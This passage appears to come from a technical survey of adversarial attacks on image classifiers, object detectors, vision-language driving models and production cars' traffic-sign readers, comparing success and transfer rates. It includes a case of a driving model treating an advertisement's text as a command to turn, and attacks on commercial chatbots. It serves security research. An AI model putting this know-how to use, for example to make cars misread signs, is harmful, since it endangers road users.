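Liu and colleagues' maps of the regions suggest why. Around the original photograph, the boundary of the true label was in nearly the same place for all five models, so an image that crossed it in one model usually crossed it in the others. Further out, the models gave different labels to the same point. When the researchers drew a plane towards a target label, the model they had left out also had a region with that label, but it was much smaller.

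Attack methods have improved a great deal since then. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred of them under one pixel limit. The comparison here covers only methods that transform the image repeatedly while computing the alteration, five of which the benchmark ran for both targeted and untargeted attacks. The benchmark built these alterations on a single ImageNet classifier and tested them on others. The percentages below are averages, calculated from the per-model results, over the seven ordinary classifiers that the attacker had no access to.

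| Method | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 96.5 | 23.7 |
| L2T | 85.5 | 77.6 |
| BSR | 84.5 | 27.0 |
| DeCoWA | 81.8 | 25.9 |
| STM | 79.3 | 15.1 |

The gap is still more than 50 points for four of the methods, but it has shrunk to 8 points for L2T. OPS is the best method at causing any error but among the weaker ones at causing a chosen error. The targeted attacks had an advantage in these comparisons, because the benchmark ran them for thirty times as many steps as the untargeted ones. Most targeted methods also scored close to zero on four of the five defended models in the benchmark. The untargeted rates on those models may be inflated, because they include images that the model would have misread without an attack.

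In 2025 Xu and colleagues made a single alteration that pushes many different images towards one chosen class. They had no access to the attacked models or their training data and relied on CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. Their best success rates were 85 percent on ImageNet classifiers and 98 percent on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) still shows the old pattern. Its attack has no pixel limit, yet its success on other classifiers is relatively low. The paper's explanation, similar to the one drawn from the 2016 maps, is that images one classifier assigns to the target class are unlikely examples of that class according to another classifier.

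The most recent results are for multimodal language models, the commercial chatbots that accept images. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs so that a model would describe a different, chosen photograph. They built the alterations on public models and tested them on commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their method succeeded 75.0 percent of the time on average across six models, compared with 58.9 percent for the best earlier method they tested and 0.1 percent for the weakest. When they repeated the test on five newer models in August 2026, the average was 66.7 percent, and individual models ranged from 55.7 to 81.2 percent.

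These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. A chatbot has no fixed list of labels, so Jia, Qin and colleagues asked it to describe both the altered photograph and the target photograph, and had another language model score how similar the two descriptions were. They counted a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 as a success, which is a looser test than producing one chosen label out of 1,000. The experiments also compare targeted attacks only with one another, so they don't show how far these rates still fall below those an untargeted attack would achieve. They do refute the conclusion many readers drew from the 2016 work, that a chosen answer almost never carries over to a model the attacker cannot inspect.

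None of these transfer tests used road-sign classifiers, which have far fewer classes than ImageNet and much more uniform images. Those differences might make a chosen label easier to transfer, but the results above don't show whether they do.

### Where the argument stops

The inclusion argument compares the best possible attacks on the same inputs. Papers report the results of particular attacks, which can come out in the opposite order. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool needed an average distance of 0.85 to cause any wrong label, while Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack reached even the hardest class with 0.51. DeepFool had missed much smaller alterations that also cause a wrong label.

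The 2026 benchmark contains a similar reversal. Against a classifier called Visformer, L2T forced the chosen label on 93.6 percent of the images but caused a wrong label on only 88.0 percent when run untargeted. Every image given the chosen label was also misclassified, so the true untargeted rate within that pixel limit is at least 93.6 percent. The untargeted figure is lower because the search was shorter. The same correction applies to any published table in which both attacks used the same images, model and limit.

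The gap also depends on which targets the researchers pick. Liu and colleagues chose labels far in meaning from the true one, which probably lowered their targeted success rates. If a study always used the nearest wrong class, its targeted attack would be as easy as an untargeted one. Most studies choose targets between these extremes, and their averages are a poor guide to any particular pair of classes.

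This matters for road signs because some pairs are very alike. A 30 limit and an 80 limit share their shape, their colours and one digit, so a classifier probably keeps them closer together than a 30 limit and a stop sign. Making it label a 30 limit as an 80 limit may be little harder than causing any error. But resemblance to the human eye is only a rough guide. In the maps of the anemone fish, the first wrong label that three of the models gave was "orange", a fruit, so the distances have to be measured on the model in question.

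Attackers may also accept any of several labels, such as different speed limits that are all too high. The best success rate for such a group of labels is at least as high as for any label in it and no higher than the untargeted rate. In the example of the 100 photographs, where an attack could force the 30 limit in 25 and the 80 limit in 10, an attacker who would accept either could succeed on between 25 and 35.

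## What happens when attackers aim at a chosen class on an object detector?

An attacker who tries to make an object detector label a stop sign as something else often makes the detector miss the sign instead. This is possible because a detector, unlike an image classifier, can output nothing for an object.

### Many boxes, one sign

A detector makes many overlapping decisions about a single sign. Chen and colleagues point out that Faster R-CNN can propose several regions of different sizes and shapes that cover the same object, so an attacker has to change the label in all of them. According to Zhao and colleagues, YOLO v3 searches for objects at three scales and reports an object found at any of them.

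Let *q*ₖ(*b*) be the score of class *k* in box *b*, *s* the source class, *t* the target class and *τ* the detection threshold. The detector stops reporting the true sign when

max *q*ₛ(*b*) < *τ*, taken over all boxes *b* on the sign.

To replace the sign cleanly with the target class, the attacker needs this and also

max *q*ₜ(*b*) ≥ *τ*.

A clean relabelling is therefore a hiding attack and an appearing attack in the same place. For Eykholt and colleagues, hiding means only that the detector no longer reports a stop sign. By that definition, every clean relabelling is also a successful hiding, so the best possible hiding attack succeeds at least as often as the best possible relabelling.

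Hiding can also succeed in more ways, because YOLO multiplies the box confidence by the class probability and lowering either one is enough. A relabelling attack has to keep the box confidence high while moving probability from one class to another. The invented example below shows the top score in each of three boxes that cover one stop sign, with a threshold of 0.25.

| Alteration | Box A | Box B | Box C | Detector reports |
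|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stop 0.81 | Stop 0.68 | Stop 0.48 | Stop |
| Lowers box confidence only | Stop 0.18 | Stop 0.21 | Stop 0.12 | Nothing |
| Changes the label in two boxes | Yield 0.56 | Yield 0.42 | Stop 0.36 | Yield, and possibly stop too |
| Changes every label but also lowers box confidence | Yield 0.21 | Yield 0.18 | Yield 0.12 | Nothing |

In the last row, the attacker has changed the label in every box but has not produced a yield sign. Chen and colleagues would count the third row as a targeted success, but the software that receives the detector's output may still find a stop sign in it.

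An alteration can relabel an object only if it concentrates the probability taken from the true class on one other class. Suppose an alteration cuts the probability of "stop sign" from 0.9 to 0.2 in a detector with 80 classes. If the other 0.8 is spread evenly over the remaining 79 classes, each gets about 0.01. Every class is then below the detection threshold, so the detector misses the sign.

### The dispute over stop signs

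In 2017, a team that included Ivan Evtimov and Kevin Eykholt altered stop signs with posters and stickers so that image classifiers misread them from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, tested whether the same signs would fool object detectors. They ran standard versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the team's photographs and videos, and then on full-resolution copies of the videos that the team sent them. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

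To test its signs, the earlier team had cropped each picture around the sign and shrunk it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. Lu and colleagues argued that accurate cropping removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle, so the test could not show whether an alteration would survive changes in either. A detector has to find its own box and places it imprecisely, so the pattern's position within the box shifts between frames. Each YOLO prediction also draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, so an attacker may have to change more of them, and pixels outside the box can influence the label.

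Zhao and colleagues later measured how much a sign's surroundings affect the attack. A sign altered to hide from YOLO v3 succeeded in 76.6 percent of outdoor frames without a pole and 53 percent with one. For Faster R-CNN, adding the pole lowered the rate from 81 to 67 percent. On a pole, the sign altered for YOLO v3 succeeded in 92.4 percent of indoor frames, almost 40 points more than outdoors. Indoor tests of a sign without a pole therefore probably overstate how well the same alteration would work at a roadside.

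Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown a physical alteration that fooled a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune. They thought a pattern that worked only occasionally, from the right viewpoint, was more likely to exist than one that worked throughout a drive. The danger they described was a targeted attack, in which someone uses a stencil and spray paint to make a detector read a stop sign as a yield sign.

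Before the end of 2017, three of the same researchers had made stop signs that did fool detectors, but only with very large changes. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Natural AE*, judged that people could not recognise the original object, and they printed and photographed two of these signs to test them again. The less altered sign succeeded from 18 percent of camera positions indoors and 27 percent outdoors, and the more altered one from 76 percent indoors and 67 percent outdoors.

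Eykholt and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the signs that Lu's team tested, then designed alterations for YOLO v2. Stickers covering only part of the sign hid it in 85.0 percent of laboratory frames, about the same as the team's poster. Outdoors, the stickers hid it in only 63.5 percent of frames (146 of 230), compared with 72.5 percent for the poster. They failed most often when part of the sign was outside the frame, probably because some of the altered area was cut off as well. Against Faster R-CNN, the stickers hid the sign in 58.9 percent of indoor frames and 18.9 percent of outdoor frames, even though that detector's higher threshold made hiding easier.

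These results showed that physical alterations can fool a detector. However, they covered only the last 30 feet (9 metres) in front of the sign, and the team left tests from moving vehicles to later work. They also did not address the stencil that Lu's team had worried about. Eykholt and colleagues said they had not tried an attack that keeps the box but changes its label.

### ShapeShifter's three stop signs

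Chen and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN at about the same time, with full access to the model. They altered one stop sign so that the detector would label it a person, another so that it would label it a sports ball, and a third to make it fail in any way. They photographed each sign indoors from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. Then they filmed each one from a car approaching at 5 to 15 miles per hour from about 200 feet, with an unaltered stop sign beside it. The detector found the unaltered sign in every frame, so distance alone cannot explain why it missed altered signs.

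| Test and aim | Images | Chosen class | Other wrong class | Nothing | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, person | 15 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Indoors, sports ball | 15 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Indoors, any failure | 15 | none set | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Driving, person | 405 | 190 | 0 | 214 | 1 |
| Driving, sports ball | 445 | 161 | 0 | 284 | 0 |
| Driving, any failure | 367 | none set | 6 | 361 | 0 |

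The 161 frames for the sports ball include one in which the detector also reported an apple.

Indoors, the stop sign altered to be detected as a person produced its chosen class far more often than the one altered to be detected as a sports ball. The detector always reported the sports-ball sign as a ball from 20 feet or more, and as a cake at 10 and 15 feet. At nearly every distance, the alteration kept the detector from reporting a stop sign, but the class it reported instead depended on how large the sign appeared in the picture.

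In the driving tests, the detector found nothing more often than it reported the chosen class for both targeted signs. For the person sign, it reported a person in 47 percent of frames and nothing in 53 percent. For the ball sign, it reported a ball in 36 percent and nothing in 64 percent. It reported a stop sign in only one of the 850 frames, so both signs almost always succeeded as hiding attacks in the looser sense of keeping the detector from reporting a stop sign.

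The recordings began at five times the distance of the farthest indoor photograph, which may explain part of the difference. At long range, an alteration may be clear enough to lower the score for "stop sign" but too blurred to raise another class above the threshold. The detector reported a ball as the car got closer to the sign, which fits this explanation, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

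The untargeted sign, designed to cause any failure, did worst indoors. The detector failed to read it as a stop sign in 73 percent of photographs, compared with 93 percent for each of the targeted signs, a gap of three photographs. Under equal limits, the best possible untargeted attack would do at least as well as any targeted one, but this test compared three particular signs, and the researchers had set the strength of each alteration by hand. When they repeated the test with fainter alterations, the untargeted sign and the one meant to pass for a ball each succeeded in 53 percent of photographs, and the one meant to pass for a person succeeded in 13 percent. An untargeted goal therefore does not guarantee that the detector will fail to read the stop sign more often, and a single sign of each kind cannot show which goal usually works better.

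The researchers set no target for this sign, but the detector reported a clock in nine of the 15 photographs, with a confidence of 0.99 in seven of them. Had they chosen "clock" in advance, they would have recorded a targeted success rate of 60 percent, compared with 40 percent for the sports ball. On the road, the detector never reported a clock for the same sign. It reported a bird in six frames and nothing in the other 361.

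Chen and colleagues also showed the 15 indoor photographs of each sign to seven other detectors, all trained on COCO. These still reported a stop sign in 60 of 105 cases for the sign meant to be detected as a person, 75 for the sports ball and 102 for the untargeted sign. Three of the seven detectors missed the person sign in most photographs, while none missed the untargeted sign in most photographs. This reverses the usual finding for classifiers, where untargeted alterations carry over better to other models. The count covers only whether the stop sign was missed, so it does not show that any other detector reported a person.

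Xue and colleagues printed two ShapeShifter signs of different strength and photographed them from 45 positions between 1 and 5 metres away. The weaker sign fooled the detector from 42 percent of positions indoors and 56 percent outdoors, and the stronger sign from 80 percent indoors and 93 percent outdoors. They counted any wrong class or missed detection as a success, so the retest confirms that the signs can prevent correct recognition, but not that they produce the chosen class. An unaltered sign never fooled the detector in the same test.

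The signs that Xue's team designed itself transferred very unevenly to other detectors. A sign made for YOLO v2 fooled that detector from 71 percent of indoor positions and SSD MobileNet from 78 percent, but Faster R-CNN from only 2 percent.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a stop sign altered with the ShapeShifter method to make a detector miss it. As a test vehicle approached from 50 metres, the sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres. A second model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel, still found the sign at both distances, because the alteration had been designed only for the detector.

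### Hiding and appearing on the road

Zhao and colleagues treated hiding and appearing attacks as separate problems and tested both on YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. For the road tests, they filmed from a car that started 25 metres from the sign and either drove straight past it or turned left at a crossroads. The percentages are shares of video frames.

| Attack and speed | Straight road | Crossroads |
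|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 6 km/h | 75 | 64 |
| Hiding, 30 km/h | 72 | 60 |
| Appearing, 6 km/h | 63 | 81 |
| Appearing, 30 km/h | 76 | 78 |

Driving faster made little difference to hiding, but the turn lowered its success rate by 11 or 12 points. Averages like these can conceal long stretches in which the detector fails almost continuously. For most of the hiding signs the team tested outdoors on YOLO v3, the average success rate was above 50 percent over the whole approach, but above 93 percent in the best run of 100 consecutive frames beyond 10 metres. A car at 30 km/h covers about 28 metres in the 3.3 seconds those 100 frames last.

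The two attacks also carried over differently to other detectors. Alterations made on YOLO v3 hid a stop sign from Mask R-CNN in only 9 percent of outdoor frames, but they made it report a nonexistent stop sign in 56 percent. The researchers suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes a real one hard to hide and a false one easy to create. If so, relabelling a sign would be difficult in two ways, since the attack has to suppress a class that the detector readily reports and raise one that it may report less readily.

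Hiding signs made on Faster R-CNN transferred much better than those made on YOLO v3. The Faster R-CNN signs succeeded in 58 to 78 percent of outdoor frames on four other detectors, including YOLO v3. Transfer therefore depends on both the model an attacker starts from and the model they attack.

### Relabelling by newer detectors

Few recent studies try to force a chosen class on a detector. Zimmer and colleagues and Yuan and Zhang both test targeted attacks on classifiers but only hiding attacks on detectors. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) compares its attack with four earlier ones on detectors, three of which are untargeted. The fourth, DPatch, has a targeted version, but it aims to make the detector report only the printed pattern rather than relabel a real object.

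One attack needs only the detector's scores and does not aim for a chosen class. It counts as a success if the confidence in the object's original class falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or lower. It succeeded on 89.7 percent of stored images with Faster R-CNN, 77.5 percent with YOLOv5 and 59.1 percent with YOLOS, which uses a transformer. As a by-product, the detector assigned some objects to a new class. In one image, it recognised a boat with a confidence of 0.91 before the attack and labelled it a cat with 0.92 afterwards. In another, it labelled a bicycle a motorbike, with a confidence of only 0.36.

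*DisPatch* (2025) also found that DETR, a transformer detector, withstood hiding attacks better than YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, although all three were vulnerable. Neither study shows whether transformers are also better at resisting attacks that aim for a chosen class.

The closest recent test of relabelling on the road is *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), in which Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues used printed patterns to make YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 read red traffic lights as green. They had full access to the models. They considered relabelling more realistic than hiding or inventing lights, because a car with a stored map of traffic lights can notice that one is missing, and invented lights tend to appear in implausible places.

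The attack changed labels as intended on stored images, but not every time. It worked most easily on a dataset with four classes. On two other datasets, with seven and 16 classes, the detector missed some traffic lights and reported others that did not exist. A pattern meant to turn red arrows green also changed the detected direction of other green arrows, presumably because the arrow symbols look similar.

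Once printed, the pattern had the same outcome as with the stop signs. In tests with a portable traffic light, one version was designed to keep the detector's box in the right place while changing the reported colour from red to green. It worked on stored images, but when the team photographed the printed version, the detector missed the red light and did not report a green one.

The team then tested the attack on a self-driving research car on a closed site. The car's software combines the detector's output over time and checks it against a map. It discarded invented lights and treated a missing one as "unknown". Where several lights governed the same lane, an unaltered light overrode the altered one. With a single light, the attack sometimes changed the label on overcast days, but under a clear sky it only slightly lowered the confidence in the red light.

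At medium distances, these changes were reliable enough that the car kept its speed towards a red light. Closer than 7 metres, the software sometimes recognised the true colour, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Within 2 metres, it always recognised the true colour, but too late, and the car stopped past the line, in the junction. These drives show that a chosen wrong label can affect how a car drives, but Pavlitska and colleagues give no success rates, so it is unclear how often it would.

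Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) had a 92.87 percent success rate with their targeted attack on road signs, far higher than ShapeShifter's. The available classes may explain much of the difference. COCO has no road signs besides the stop sign, so Chen's team had to aim at objects such as people and balls. In a detector trained on many signs, the wrong label may be much closer to the right one, as red and green are for a traffic light. Chen and colleagues also doubted that a safety system would need to recognise sports balls. ShapeShifter's low targeted rates are therefore poor evidence that relabelling one road sign as another is equally difficult.

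### Models that answer in words

Some newer driving systems replace separate detection and planning steps with a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and text and outputs text or driving commands. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) names Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD as examples and calls their robustness to printed patterns a major concern.

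The obstacles described so far do not apply directly to models that answer in words. Such a model need not produce overlapping boxes that an attacker has to make agree, and it may have no threshold below which a sign goes undetected. A targeted attack would aim for a particular sentence or manoeuvre, and an untargeted one for any wrong answer. A hiding attack would make the model drive as if the sign were not there.

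Comparing results also becomes harder. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested several such models in the driving simulator CARLA, and first had to convert their outputs to a common form because each model produces output in its own format.

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that earlier attacks work better on detectors because a detector's output is simpler. Its own method disrupts the model's internal representation of the image instead of trying to force particular words, so that the error can spread to any task the model performs. This is closer to an untargeted attack than to a targeted one.

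Ordinary writing can also cause a wrong action that an attacker has chosen. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a test in which a model received six camera views of a city street with a misleading advertisement and responded with a command to turn right. The model appears to have treated words meant for passers-by as an instruction. An object detector can't make this error because it only locates and labels objects.

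The same model also made a dangerous mistake with an unaltered sign. When instructed to drive forward, it issued the command to drive despite a "Road Closed" sign. Researchers who had not first tested the model on unaltered signs would have counted such a failure as a successful hiding attack.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial chatbots and succeeded in about two thirds of attempts or more, which suggests that a chosen answer may be easier to force on these models than on the detector that ShapeShifter attacked. But they changed the pixels of stored images directly, while a model in a car would see any alteration through its own camera, from changing distances and in several frames.

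## Do these attacks work on production cars?

Some of these attacks work on production cars. Researchers have hidden stop signs from one car, made two cars display signs that did not exist, and made a Tesla read a 35 mph limit as 85. But in the largest test so far, most attacks failed on most cars, and the attack that had performed best in the laboratory never worked.

Attackers can't inspect a production car's software, so they have to develop attacks on other models and rely on them transferring to the car. The car also combines many frames into the single result it gives the driver.

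### Thirty combinations, two successes

Wang and colleagues looked for the published hiding attacks most likely to work on a car whose vision system they could not inspect. They kept only attacks that had worked in physical tests on a detector other than the one used to build them. Only the attacks by Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues qualified. None of the three teams had published its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original teams.

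On the original models, the reproductions of Eykholt's and Jia's attacks came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and the reproduction of Zhao's attack succeeded more often than the original (84.5 percent against 60.5). Poor reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain the failures that followed, although a reproduced attack that matches the published result on the original model may still transfer to other models less well than the original attack would.

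The team borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. It agreed with the manufacturers not to identify them, but disclosed that they are four of these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs and one recognized both, for a total of five car-sign pairings. The researchers tested the three attacks on each pairing, building each attack on two source models (YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN), for a total of 30 combinations.

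The testers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs on every drive. The signs were put up only for the test, so no map could have listed them, and map data cannot explain why the attacks failed.

| Car | Sign | Combinations tested | Succeeded on all three drives | Succeeded on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
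| Car 1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Car 2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Car 2 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Car 3 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Car 4 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The attacks succeeded in two of 30 combinations, or 6.67 percent. The three original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent on models other than those used to build the attacks.

The original transfer rates did not even predict which attacks would do better. Eykholt's attack, with the lowest rate at 18.9 percent, and Zhao's, at 46.1 percent, each produced one of the two successes. Jia's had the highest rate, 89.8 percent, but failed in all ten of its combinations, although it had also fooled a real car in its own paper. Each of the two successful attacks worked when the team built it on one source model and failed against the same car when the team built it on the other.

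Each combination of car, sign and source model succeeded on all three drives or on none. If every combination had the same small chance of success on each drive, the odds of six successes falling into two complete sets of three would be below one in a million. Success therefore evidently depended on the combination rather than on luck, so testing more cars, more signs and other lighting would be more informative than repeating the same drives. Still, three drives cannot rule out a moderate success rate for any one combination, because an attack that works half the time fails three times in a row in one case out of eight.

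The researchers say they kept the number of drives small because thirty per test would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed completely in that time. Earlier work on real cars involved less testing. Jia's team had tried each attack on its car only once, which Wang's team confirmed with them.

The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That is too high, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands. The team tested only one model from each of four of those brands, and models of the same brand may run different software. Results varied even within one car, as two attacks made Car 2 miss the stop sign but none made it miss the speed limit sign.

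Car 2 did worse against these two attacks than the research models did in the original papers, and the reason is unknown. The researchers suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that production software lags behind the latest research models, but they had no way to check. They reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

### Signs that the car remembers

The gap between 51.6 and 6.67 percent led Wang and colleagues to examine what a car does with a sign after detecting it. They showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove the car past where the sign had stood.

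Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. Car 2 displayed the stop sign until it had passed the sign's position, and all three cars displayed the speed limit as they passed it. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had driven past its position, however long that took. Car 1 lacked this spatial memorization and dropped the sign from memory in every trial.

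In such a car, a hiding attack has to succeed throughout the approach, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. To put numbers on this, the researchers divide the approach into moments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the car can detect a sign from a distance *d*, drives at speed *v* and needs a time *t* to store it, the number of moments is

*m* = *d* / (*v* · *t*).

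At 30 mph, a car covers 30 metres in a little over two seconds. That gives it about two chances to store a sign if each takes a full second, or between four and five if each takes half a second.

Suppose that an attack has the same chance *x* of succeeding at each moment, and that the moments are independent. A hiding attack must succeed at all of them, so its chance over the whole approach is

*x*ᵐ.

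An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every moment, so its chance is

1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ.

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, about 3.1 percent. The appearing attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, about 96.9 percent, even though both attacks have the same success rate per frame.

| Success at each moment | Hiding, five moments | Appearing, five moments |
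|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | 41.0% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 70% | 16.8% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 59.0% | over 99.9% |

A hiding attack that must work at all five of five moments needs an 87 percent success rate at each one to have an even chance overall. An appearing attack that has to work at only one of the five needs 13 percent.

In practice, an attack's success at one moment is not independent of its success at others, which narrows the gap between the two attacks. If each attack succeeds or fails at all moments together, both have the same chance *x*. However the moments are linked, a hiding attack can't succeed more often than it does at its worst moment, and an appearing attack can't succeed less often than it does at its best. So with equal success rates at every moment, hiding is at least as hard as appearing in any car that remembers signs.

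An attack's average success rate over an approach also doesn't show where it fails. The paper gives the example of an attack that never works in one half of the approach and always works in the other, so its average is 50 percent. In a car that remembers signs, a hiding attack with this pattern would always fail, and an appearing attack would always succeed.

The researchers call spatial memorization a potentially major factor in the 6.67 percent success rate. Their formulas reasonably support this, but their car tests do not. Car 1 does not remember signs and resisted all six combinations, so it must have resisted them for some other reason. Both successes were against Car 2, which does remember signs. In the 22 failures on Cars 2, 3 and 4, memory may have compensated for the car missing the sign in most frames, or the attack may not have transferred to the car. The test cannot distinguish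 these explanations because the cars do not show their frame-by-frame detections.

At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, which gives it roughly six times as many chances to store the sign as it would have at 30 mph. If the model is right, the rooftop was a harsher test of hiding attacks than ordinary traffic, and some combinations that failed there might work at normal speed. The two successes are also more striking, because the drives began about 50 metres from the sign, beyond the distance at which the car would normally detect it, and the altered sign had to escape detection during many seconds of slow approach in all three drives.

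### Published attacks, scored again

Few laboratories can buy a fleet of cars, so Wang and colleagues also used their formulas to estimate how well published attacks would work against a car that stores the signs it detects. They printed the attacks on stop signs, recorded them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and measured the share of frames in which each attack succeeded in each 5-metre range. They then used the formulas to calculate a success rate for the car's whole approach to the sign.

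| Attack | Model attacked | Average over frames | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, Eykholt | The one it was built on | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Hiding, Zhao | The one it was built on | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Hiding, Jia | The one it was built on | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Hiding, Eykholt | Six others | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Hiding, Zhao | Six others | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Hiding, Jia | Six others | 35.7% | 11.0% |
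| Appearing, Zhao | The one it was built on | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Appearing, Zhao | Six others | 31.7% | 64.2% |

The ranking of Zhao's two attacks depends on how success is measured. Counted by frames, the hiding attack was three times as successful as the appearing attack on the model the researchers built them on. Counted over the car's whole approach, the appearing attack was about twice as successful on that model and about five times as successful on the six other detectors.

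The steep falls for Eykholt's and Jia's attacks occur because each works poorly at some distances. Eykholt's attack succeeded in every frame beyond 25 metres, but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres from the sign. Jia's did well close up but dropped to 3.1 percent between 15 and 20 metres. High success at other distances raises the average but doesn't make up for these weak ranges, because the car needs to detect the sign only once.

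The exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the effect. Each is an average over three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph, and twenty assumed storage times, from a twentieth of a second to a full second, so the number of moments ranges from about 2 to more than 50. Applying the formula to the frame rates of Zhao's hiding attack gives a success rate of 73 percent with two moments, 46 percent with five and 4 percent with twenty. The parked-car trials showed that one second is long enough to store a sign, but the team did not test shorter times, so the number of moments for these cars is unknown. If they need a full second, Zhao's attack would still succeed on roughly 70 percent of approaches at 30 mph, provided the attacker had full access to the car's model.

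The formula also simplifies by treating the share of frames in which the sign is hidden as the chance of hiding it for the whole stretch. If the detector misses the sign in 80 percent of the frames, it may still catch it often enough for the car to store it, or the detections may be so isolated that the car's software ignores them. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows how many detections a car requires before it stores a sign.

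Scoring by approach also makes technical improvements look smaller. One refinement raised the average success rate of Eykholt's appearing attack from 67.6 to 82.8 percent of frames, but only from 98.2 to 100 percent when scored by approach, because the simpler version had almost always succeeded at some point.

The transfer results for hiding, between 11 and 14.5 percent, are not far from the 6.67 percent on the four cars, and the researchers take this as support for their explanation. The comparison is loose because the estimates are for 25 to 35 mph, while the cars drove at 5 mph, where the formula predicts much lower rates. The transfer results are also averages over six detectors, each of which an attack partly fools, whereas on each of the four cars an attack works either every time or never.

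### False signs on two cars

If memory helps appearing attacks, they should do well on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the *DiffSign* attack, has the best test of this so far. Its researchers, two of whom had also worked on the four-car study, drove two cars from leading brands past planted objects, ten times for each scenario, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. The objects were meant to be read as a 5 km/h speed limit sign or, by one of the cars, as a sign warning of children crossing. A drive counted as a success if the car displayed the intended sign.

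The attack succeeded on 97 percent of drives. After each drive, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign stored on one drive could not count again on the next.

Against research models, the attack succeeded in an average of 83.3 percent of frames across different signs, distances, angles and lighting. Its lowest success rate was 47.8 percent, for stop signs at night. DiffSign argues that memorization would raise even this rate to 100 percent in a real car. That is plausible by the formula above, but it is an inference. The paper's road tests left out stop signs because one of the cars could not read them.

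The success rates of 97 percent for appearing attacks and 6.67 percent for hiding attacks are consistent with spatial memorization, but they come from different cars, signs and generations of attack. The DiffSign study tested only its own appearing attack on the cars, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from memorization and how much from a better attack. The same study found that Zhao's older appearing attack succeeded in 98.6 percent of simulated scenes against the detector it was built on, but mostly in under 5 percent against other detectors, so the attack method matters a great deal.

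The result counts against an earlier explanation by Jia and colleagues, who concluded that appearing and targeted attacks carry over less well than hiding and untargeted ones. They argued that a hiding attack only has to remove the features that give a sign away, while an appearing attack has to imitate the features of the target class, and a targeted attack has to do both. The pattern held for their own alterations across several research detectors. But they measured success frame by frame, and a production car that remembers signs can make up for a low success rate per frame.

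### Tests that aimed at a particular limit

No one in either study tried to make a car read one real sign as another. Jia's team had a targeted attack, but it tested only its hiding and untargeted attacks on its 2021 car, and both worked.

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman International reported the earliest test of a targeted attack on a production car in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They altered speed limit signs so that the car would read each one as a specific different limit. They then drove one car past the signs on a test track in Israel's Negev desert, at 30 to 70 km/h and over several hours of the day, and recorded what its sign-reading system reported. They had no access to the system's internal model. The system reacted in one of four ways.

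| Reaction of the car | How the team counted it |
|---|---|
| Read the true limit | Failure |
| Read the limit the team had chosen | Success |
| Showed no reaction | Failure |
| Froze for about a minute | Success |

About 40 percent of the signs succeeded, and those that did worked on almost every lap. That figure combines chosen misreadings with frozen systems, so the targeted success rate is lower unless the freezes were rare. It also leaves out the drives with no reaction, on the reasoning that a car which ignores an altered sign has handled it sensibly. Wang's team would have counted those drives as successes for the attacker, because the driver did not see the limit. The share of signs that kept the car from showing the right limit is therefore at least 40 percent, and probably higher.

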